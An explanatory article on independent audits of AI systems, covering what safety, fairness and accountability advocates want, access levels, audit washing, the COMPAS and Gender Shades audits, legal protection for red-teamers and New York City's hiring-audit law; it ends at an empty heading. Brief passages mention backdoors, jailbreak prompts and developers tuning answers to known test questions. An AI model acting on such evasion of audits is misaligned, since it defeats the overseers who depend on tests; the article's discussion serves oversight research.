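# Independent audits of AI systems: what safety, fairness and accountability advocates each expect from them

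## What an independent audit is, and what three groups want from it

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation that makes or runs it, by a party outside that organisation's control. The organisation is called the auditee. The auditor compares the findings with expectations set beforehand, such as a law, a technical standard or the auditee's public promises. Newspapers, universities, campaign groups, consultancies and public agencies have done this kind of work on systems ranging from software that sorts job applications to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

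*Data Patching* (2026), a study of digital public services, lists what makes an audit workable: an object to examine, a standard to judge it by, and a person or organization that can explain or respond to a problem. People who disagree about AI audits mostly disagree about what these should be. Safety advocates worry mainly about severe harm, including deliberate misuse and loss of human control over AI. Fairness advocates worry about systems that treat groups of people unequally. Accountability advocates want those who build or use AI to explain themselves and bear consequences. Many people belong to more than one group. All three groups call for independent audits, but they often want different kinds of examination.

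### Neighbouring practices

Most testing of AI is internal, done by the developer's own staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems in-house and chose which methods and results to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to want an outsider as well: close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and launch dates put pressure on safety staff to sign off early. Twitter, for example, had already checked its picture-cropping software for bias when users began posting test images and saw the software repeatedly pick out the white faces, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021). Twitter then published the code, ran a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, and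 stopped automatic cropping for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

A stress test, also called red-teaming, is a search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail. Both developers and auditors run stress tests. A list of successful attacks is not an audit on its own, because an audit also requires a standard for how well the system should resist attacks and a judgment of whether it meets that standard.

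Certification is a mark or document stating that a product meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues cite a figure of 22 billion products a year that receive the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation. Certification does not always require an outside examination. Under the European Union's CE marking, manufacturers of many goods declare conformity themselves, and only higher-risk products need an accredited outside assessor.

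Government inspectors have the powers of the state. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reads documents, interviews staff, runs tests and grades what it finds on a four-step scale. A private auditor could do all of that, but the regulator can also fine offenders, as it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The distinction between inspection and auditing is not sharp. The regulator calls these examinations audits, and Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count them as audits in *AI auditing*. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing of leading AI companies, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight.

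### Three older practices

A financial audit checks whether an organisation's accounts are true. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Shareholders needed a way to check on managers they could not watch. Since the 1980s auditors have also examined whether a firm's processes control risks. AI auditing takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing, along with some warnings. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing it and about $27 million for advising it, so the firm stood to lose a lot of income if it displeased its client. Accountants also speak of an "expectations gap" between the public, who take a clean audit to mean that there was no fraud, and auditors, who promise less than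 that.

Paired testing grew out of the American civil rights movement. Civic groups and researchers began working together in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination, and by the 1970s the federal housing department was paying for large studies in which Black and white testers with matching stories went looking for homes. If a landlord treated them differently, race was the most likely explanation. Researchers later used written applications instead of testers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The method gives clear answers, but only about a small part of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, although much of the discrimination happened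 after the callback. Researchers can identify which employers discriminated if both members of a pair approach the same employer; otherwise they can only estimate how common discrimination is.

Safety audits check whether an organisation controls its hazards. They date back to nineteenth-century British factories, where unions pressed for some check on employers. Auditors use checklists, interviews and site visits to compare what a business does with what it says it does and what the law requires. Mökander stresses that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than from a broken part, so these auditors study an organisation's practices as well as its machines. They depend on the organisation's cooperation, and the audit can become box-ticking. Aviation shows the danger of weakening an auditor's independence. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft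 crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management.

These traditions differ in aim as well as method. Mökander observes that professional auditors seek to reassure, whereas the activist researchers behind paired testing set out to provoke a reaction. AI auditing has inherited both aims.

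### The claim each group wants tested

Safety advocates would like an auditor to confirm that no severe failure will occur, whatever users type and whatever attackers try. No number of clean tests can prove this, because one failure on an untried input would refute it. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 queries at random from a system's ordinary traffic and sees no dangerous answer. A standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of clean trials, puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. For a system that answers a hundred million queries a day, that could still mean 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their queries deliberately. Casper and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors must guess which ones are worth trying. They add that tests from outside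 are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour) or prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

Safety auditors therefore also use indirect evidence, such as how the company decides on a release, who can stop one, and whether its "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough, is sound. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can be right about the audited product but wrong about the company, for instance when the public version has strict controls while staff use an internal version with wider permissions.

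Fairness advocates want an audit to compare groups, to find out whether the system rejects, flags or misjudges women more often than men, for example, or Black applicants more often than white ones. An auditor can answer that from a finite sample, within a margin of error. It is harder to decide what to compare. An auditor can test treatment, by changing only the marker of race or sex and checking whether the decision changes. Or the auditor can use real people's data to compare outcomes, such as the share of each group that the system selects, or accuracy, meaning how often the system is wrong about each group. Much of the software that makes high-stakes decisions does not take race or sex as an input, so auditors have no marker to change, and according to Vecchione and colleagues most algorithm auditors measure differences in results instead. Their findings then depend on whose data they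 used. When the consultancy ORCAA audited an assessment tool sold by the hiring company HireVue, it reported no bias but gave no details of the dataset, which makes it hard to tell whether the finding would hold for other applicants.

Accountability advocates want an audit to establish that a particular organisation did what the law and its own promises require, and that it will answer for any failure to do so. An audit that checks only whether the organisation followed a law or its own published rules is a compliance audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates the need to answer for failures with Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could put a grievance to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter by arms. Kun argues that accountability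 needs a forum that can demand information, discuss it with the party responsible and impose a sanction: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." By this standard, even a flawless measurement does not provide accountability if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Access and assurance

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging a piece of software without reading its source code. An auditor with inside access can also examine one or more of the following: the numbers that training has set inside the model, the training data, company documents, or what staff say when questioned. The level of inside access varies. An auditor may see only the probability the model gave each word, or may be allowed to train the model further to check for harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

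*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, since it yields direct evidence about the actual system, while very broad access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two positions are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the claim being audited. Queries from outside can reveal a gap between groups, but they can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the flaw in place. These limits are more serious for the safety claim, and researchers have since tried to measure them by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Queries also can't show who approved a release over whose objections, so auditors need meeting minutes, emails and interviews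 to establish that.

Assurance is how much confidence an auditor's conclusion justifies, given what the auditor examined, the access they had and the methods they used. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI companies. Assurance can be high even when the findings are bad, since an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

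People who read an audit may also trust the system more than the audit justifies. Critics call it audit washing when a weak or narrow audit makes a system look better examined than it was. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how this can happen even when auditors follow a standard. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, and a 2020 standard sets out how a laboratory should test the software before relying on it. Jin and colleagues read five public test reports and found that all five could pass as compliant. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to find where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly, but none of the reports set such limits. The standard uses verbs like "address" and "consider", which let a laboratory comply with little or no testing. At least one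 federal court has nonetheless counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results. Five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories were less independent than the auditors most advocates have in mind, because they were testing software they wanted to use, but the same loose wording would let any auditor comply with little or no testing.

The table lists what each group typically expects from a full audit, rather than the minimum anyone would accept. Individual advocates differ.

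| Group | Claim to test | Object examined | Evidence | Access needed | Reader | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | No severe failure or misuse will occur | Models, their safeguards, and the company's controls | Stress tests, tests for dangerous abilities, safety cases, staff interviews | Inside access to models, documents and staff | Company leaders, regulators, insurers | Repairs, or a delayed or cancelled release |
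| Fairness advocates | The system treats groups alike on a stated measure | The decisions of one system in use | Matched tests; selection and error rates by group | Black-box access at least, plus data on who belongs to which group | People affected, the system's users, courts | Correction or withdrawal, and redress for those harmed |
| Accountability advocates | The organisation kept to the law and its promises, and will answer for breaches | The organisation's conduct | Records, interviews, test results, testimony | Documents and staff; failing that, public records and black-box tests | Regulators, courts, the press, the public | An explanation, a sanction and a change of conduct |

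Stress tests serve all three purposes. Safety auditors use them to look for the worst case. Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson here from penetration testing, the practice of hiring experts to break into a computer network. If the experts get in easily, the defences are weak, but even if they fail, a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. Fairness testers look for the group that a system fails, as the Twitter users did with their pictures.

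Accountability advocates can use a stress test to challenge a company publicly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that it advised a 99% confidence threshold for public safety work, and the ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%. The result is weak evidence of the product's average error rate, but the test drew Amazon into a public argument about the settings police were likely to use.

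### Two definitions

Birhane and colleagues include the accountability advocates' demand in their definition of an audit. They define it as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that measures the target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit objective. This covers work by reporters and campaigners who have only public access, but not academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. The definition is loose about independence, since a team inside the developer's company can qualify if it is separate enough from the engineers.

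Brundage and colleagues write about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". Without the evaluation against standards, a company could pass by claiming very little. They give the example of a firm that says only that it thought about safety before release. They mention accountability in an appendix as a further motive, after better safety and more confident investment. Their four risk categories do not include unequal treatment, although their glossary mentions biased outputs under unintended behaviour.

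Under these definitions, a newspaper's outside investigation of a chatbot is an audit for Birhane and colleagues but only an "assessment" for Brundage and colleagues. A confidential review that helps an insurer set a premium could meet the 2026 definition, but would meet the 2024 one only if someone intended it to hold the developer to account. The 2024 definition relies on purpose, which is hard to observe and doesn't guarantee strong evidence. The stricter 2026 definition requires access, which the company being audited usually controls, so a company that refuses access can never fail such an audit. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a single kind of audit can serve every purpose, because an audit strict enough for situations with little trust would be needlessly burdensome when a buyer only wants some reassurance.

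### How often audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues also tried to find out what audits achieve. They collected 341 academic studies related to auditing, published from 2018 to 2022, by reading through the proceedings of several computing conferences and running keyword searches in two larger libraries. Some studies audited a product, a model or a dataset, and others discussed auditing as a practice. The researchers then reviewed reports and web pages from law firms, consultancies, newsrooms, civil society groups and government bodies, and noted for each the setting, the methods and any change that followed. They defined change broadly, including press coverage of a previously overlooked harm.

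Even so, they describe effects such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule as fairly uncommon, and academic authors often did not seek such effects. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability".

Journalists achieved the most. Birhane and colleagues credit reporting by ProPublica and The Markup, two American investigative newsrooms, with helping to bring about a US Justice Department settlement that made Facebook give up a tool for targeting housing advertisements, and with the end of a formula for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and their lawyers achieved nearly as much. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped to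 stop an algorithm that graded school-leavers and another that sorted visa applications.

The comparison is rough because the researchers picked prominent organisations outside academia, whose successes are easy to find, and compared them with hundreds of ordinary conference papers, whose influence may take years to appear. The survey gives no percentage of audits that led to change, and it could not have produced a reliable one. Its account of what makes audits effective is more useful. Audits tended to have effects when the auditor named a specific target, made specific demands and worked with the people who had been harmed. Whether the audit came before or after release, and whether the audited organisation had hired the auditor, mattered less by themselves.

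Being hired by the company it audited also caused problems for ORCAA. HireVue set the audit's scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

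## Two audits nobody commissioned: a court risk score and face-analysis software

Unlike ORCAA's audit of HireVue, two of the best-known fairness audits had no client. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score some American courts consult to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2018 two researchers tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Both teams picked their own question, data and measure, and nobody had promised to act on the results. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's conclusion outright. All the makers of the face-analysis software released new versions within about seven months.

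### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants scores from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire of more than 130 items, some filled in from official records. Race is not an input. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the company provides little documentation of how the score works.

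Outsiders had done little to check whether such scores treated racial groups alike. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods, which found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often by the tool's developers. The US attorney general had asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study possible bias, but the commission was not doing so.

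The reporters never ran the software. They chose Broward County in Florida because it is large, uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a random check of 400 cases, they found a matching error rate of 3.75%. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, so the study measured crimes only indirectly, through arrests.

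To compare errors, they dropped people they could not follow for two years, which left 7,214. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. The table gives the results for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
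| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk.

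The reporters also used a statistical method called regression to compare defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later conduct. They found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This result is less secure than the table because it depends on modelling the effect of age correctly. Researchers who later tried to reconstruct the score concluded that it does not change with age in a straight line and that, allowing for this, it does not necessarily depend on race.

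ProPublica published its data, which allowed Barenstein (2019) to find a large mistake in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* shows that the reporters dropped people with less than two years of records only if those people had not reoffended, so the sample contained 998 too many reoffenders. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate hardly changes. ProPublica's main finding still held, but anyone who used its data to calculate how often a higher-risk label was correct would have got too high a figure.

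### The maker's reply

Northpointe produced a 37-page critique. In a summary on its website, *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias". Its central point is that among people whom COMPAS rated higher risk, roughly the same share of each race went on to reoffend (the last row of the table). Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value, and a score has predictive parity when the value is equal across groups. A judge who saw a higher-risk label could draw about the same conclusion from it whatever the defendant's race.

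The company also objected that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers this convincingly. When the reporters counted only high scores, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get the label, so the stricter cut-off widened the relative gap.

That left two correct sets of figures and opposite conclusions about fairness.

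### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic ties the two sets of figures together. Four quantities describe how a score performs in any one group:

- p is the share of the group that reoffends, also called the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
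- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. There are N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend, and dividing the false alarms by that number gives the false positive rate. N cancels out:

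FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is different, the false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose a risk score is applied to two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 17%. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

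The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%. If they kept a flag's meaning at a 60% chance of reoffending, they would miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If they still caught 60% of reoffenders, a flag in the first group would have to mean about a 78% chance of reoffending, so the same flag would mean different things in different groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in extreme cases, such as a score with no false positives.

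In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind. Based on the identity and the table's figures, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which raised the ratio, and its flags were slightly more reliable for black defendants, which lowered it a little.

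ProPublica had tried to avoid the effect of base rates by using likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders flagged by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. This difference is inconclusive, because the same identity makes the ratios differ whenever PPV is equal and base rates are not. ProPublica also wrongly took the ratios to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants.

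The right measure depends partly on whose position one takes. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is his chance of getting the label anyway. A judge facing a labelled defendant needs the positive predictive value. The right measure also depends on what the court does with the label. Chouldechova works through a simple policy in which labelled defendants get a longer sentence. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the groups by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the label added a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. If the label brought help instead, such as a place on a support programme, a false positive would do much less harm.

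So an audit can measure a disparity, but it can't settle which standard of fairness to apply. Even if Northpointe had given ProPublica the source code, someone with authority over the courts would still have had to choose the measure. The base rate is also disputable. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, then 51% overstates the difference in conduct, and the reliability that Northpointe defended is reliability at predicting arrests.

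### What followed for COMPAS

ProPublica's audit had its largest effect on research. Barenstein describes its data as perhaps the most widely used in the study of algorithmic fairness. Its effect on defendants is harder to find. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, credits the audit with a "reevaluation" of the algorithm's use but does not specify who re-evaluated it or what they decided. The analysis also misstates the finding, claiming that COMPAS predicted a 77% higher likelihood of reoffending for black people. ProPublica found that black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher risk score for violent crime, after adjusting for other factors.

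ProPublica audited risk scores, but judges decide whom to detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override the scores, and that introducing them has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Readers therefore can't tell from the error rates how many people stayed in jail because a score wrongly rated them high risk. To find that out, an auditor would need to compare judges' decisions with and without the score.

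### Gender Shades

The second audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested face-analysis services sold online by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++). Anyone could send in a photograph and get back a label, "male" or "female". The researchers had only black-box access.

In two photo collections that researchers commonly used for testing, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do well on them while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three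 "darker".

Overall the services labelled between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but their error rates varied widely across groups defined by both skin type and sex. The table shows those error rates as of spring 2017, along with the results of a second test in August 2018. The "gap" is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Gap in 2018 (percentage points) |
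|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

Poorer-quality photographs from some African parliaments could have skewed the results, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included people of many skin types. The pattern was the same, with error rates of 24% to 36% for darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

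### The follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru's team had sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names left out. The names became public in February 2018, in the *New York Times* and then at an academic conference. Computer security researchers who find a flaw similarly give the maker some time to respond before they tell the public.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then ran the same photographs through the three products again and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. All three named companies had released new versions, IBM in 66 days and the others in about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap, and IBM had halved it. Errors for other groups did not rise as a result, and overall accuracy improved. Amazon misclassified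 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. On this measure, both performed much as the named companies had fifteen months earlier.

The companies could satisfy the face-analysis auditors by making a better product, so no conflict like the one over COMPAS arose. The test assigned each photograph a correct label, and nobody stood to lose if the software got more of them right.

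### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result the day after it came out. In the post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, the head of AI at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made several complaints.

Amazon's best argument is that the audit tested the wrong function for the conclusions people were drawing. Its Rekognition software offers both facial analysis, which assigns general labels such as sex or the presence of a beard, and facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon states that the two use different technology and training data. Police looking for a suspect would use recognition, and errors in guessing sex don't show how often recognition would identify the wrong person. Buolamwini replied, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not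 followed*, that police can use sex labels to narrow a search. That makes the audit relevant to policing, but it did not measure recognition's error rate.

Amazon also complained about the confidence threshold, as it had with the ACLU's test, saying the researchers had not stated how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer. Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, and that customers often leave the default settings alone. IBM's figures show another problem with confidence thresholds. Using its own copy of the test and counting only answers above 99% confidence, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its new version, whereas the follow-up audit found 16.97%. In the original audit, IBM's software was close to fully confident about lighter faces and often much less so about darker-skinned women. A high threshold therefore leaves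 out many of the faces that the software has trouble classifying. Those people get no answer instead of a wrong one, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the customer does next.

Two complaints were about evidence. The audit tested the product before Amazon updated it in November 2018, and AWS says a new trial on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups found no significant difference in accuracy. AWS also reports a recognition test that produced no false matches at 99% confidence. These results may well be right, but the post does not include the images or a breakdown of the errors, and AWS sorted people by ethnicity, while the audit used skin type. Buolamwini responded to the complaint about the older version by asking how many customers had moved to the new one.

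No accuracy test could resolve the underlying disagreement. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) argues that customers can abuse these services "regardless of accuracy". Around 45 AI researchers from universities and companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft then asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld reported in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. In May 2019, Buolamwini took the findings to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Buolamwini, 2019).

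### Publicity as a sanction

In these cases the forum that Kun requires for accountability was the press, and its sanction was embarrassment. Did it work?

There is decent evidence that Gender Shades caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for the group in which the study had found the most errors. IBM also said its contact with Buolamwini informed a new database of a million face images, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

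The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody tested those two in 2017 and they may also have improved, from a worse start. It also covers only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was selling to police and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the first study. Kairos's chief executive had written about the audit, yet its product still failed with more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, which is hard to explain if publicity alone leads companies to improve. Being named alongside competitors who might fix the problem first probably put more pressure on a company than just knowing about the problem. But the audit can't separate that pressure from the effect of the private warning in December, from which three companies learned exactly where their products were failing.

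It is less clear whether the vendors fixed anything beyond what the auditors had measured. The researchers withheld the photographs during this period, so the vendors could not train on them. But the vendors knew which countries' parliaments the pictures came from and could have built a very similar set. A test on a new, equally balanced set of faces would have shown whether the improvements extended beyond the original test.

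The industry still had problems with other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested whether 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell if two photographs were of the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The study covered most of the industry, so it doesn't show how the three repaired products performed, but it is a good reason not to assume that repairing one function repairs another. IBM's repair also did some harm, because the company took the pictures for its more diverse database from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

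The most drastic changes came later and had little to do with error rates. In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. By then several American cities had restricted or banned it, and campaigners and members of Congress had cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and agencies. The audit gave them evidence, but it's hard to believe companies would have given up police customers over it without the campaigns and protests.

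Publicity is an unreliable sanction for the same reasons. It had the most effect where the companies sold to many customers, had named rivals and could fix the fault without a trade-off. Northpointe could dispute the findings because it sold to courts and public agencies, the defendants had no choice of product, and equalising one measure would have made the other unequal.

### The legal position of uninvited testers

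ProPublica faced little legal risk from Northpointe because it had obtained the scores from a sheriff under a public-records law. Auditors who test a private company's product directly face more. The company's terms of service may forbid automated queries, false accounts or any use other than the advertised one, and in the United States auditors have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced the risk by submitting photographs to a face-analysis service as ordinary customers would. That approach works for a product on open sale, but not for an auditor who needs to pose as a job applicant of a different race, as paired testers have done for decades.

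Auditors now face less risk of prosecution for breaking a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with invented profiles, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though that category may not include testing for bias. Companies can still sue auditors for breach of contract or close their accounts.

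To find out whether a chatbot will help with a weapon, safety testers have to ask it to, which the terms of service prohibit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that fear of suspension or legal action was discouraging useful research. They asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not shut their accounts for the same work. In their view, the companies' own researcher-access programmes were a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

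A tester and a criminal may type the same request, which makes it hard for a company to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that outside bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal to those they suspend. Vetting takes time and tends to favour people with institutions behind them, and the Twitter users who noticed the cropping problem would probably not have applied.

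Protecting testers from reprisal does not ensure that anyone deals with the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs and protect those who report, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system is meant for cases where one trick defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, because a tester who tells only one company leaves the others open. The Gender Shades team disclosed its findings to three companies itself, which was manageable because it had one kind of error to report and a known list of vendors.

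The response so far has been partial. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some research on model safety. In October 2024, American officials declined to exempt AI researchers from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, partly because they thought the real problem was companies' control over researchers' accounts. In the European Union, companies that signed the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. A separate law gives some researchers a right to data from large online platforms. The code's promise applies to evaluators whom companies admit under its access rules, so an auditor who tests a product against its maker's wishes still depends mostly on the maker choosing not to retaliate.

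## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

A government can spare auditors the risk of retaliation by making the audit compulsory. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening people with certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

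The law relies on publicity. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, a job-seeker is supposed to see that a company uses AI in hiring, read the audit, and decide whether the software is likely to be biased against her. Employers who want applicants would then buy fairer software. But the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, and in practice each employer decides whether the law covers it.

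### What the law requires

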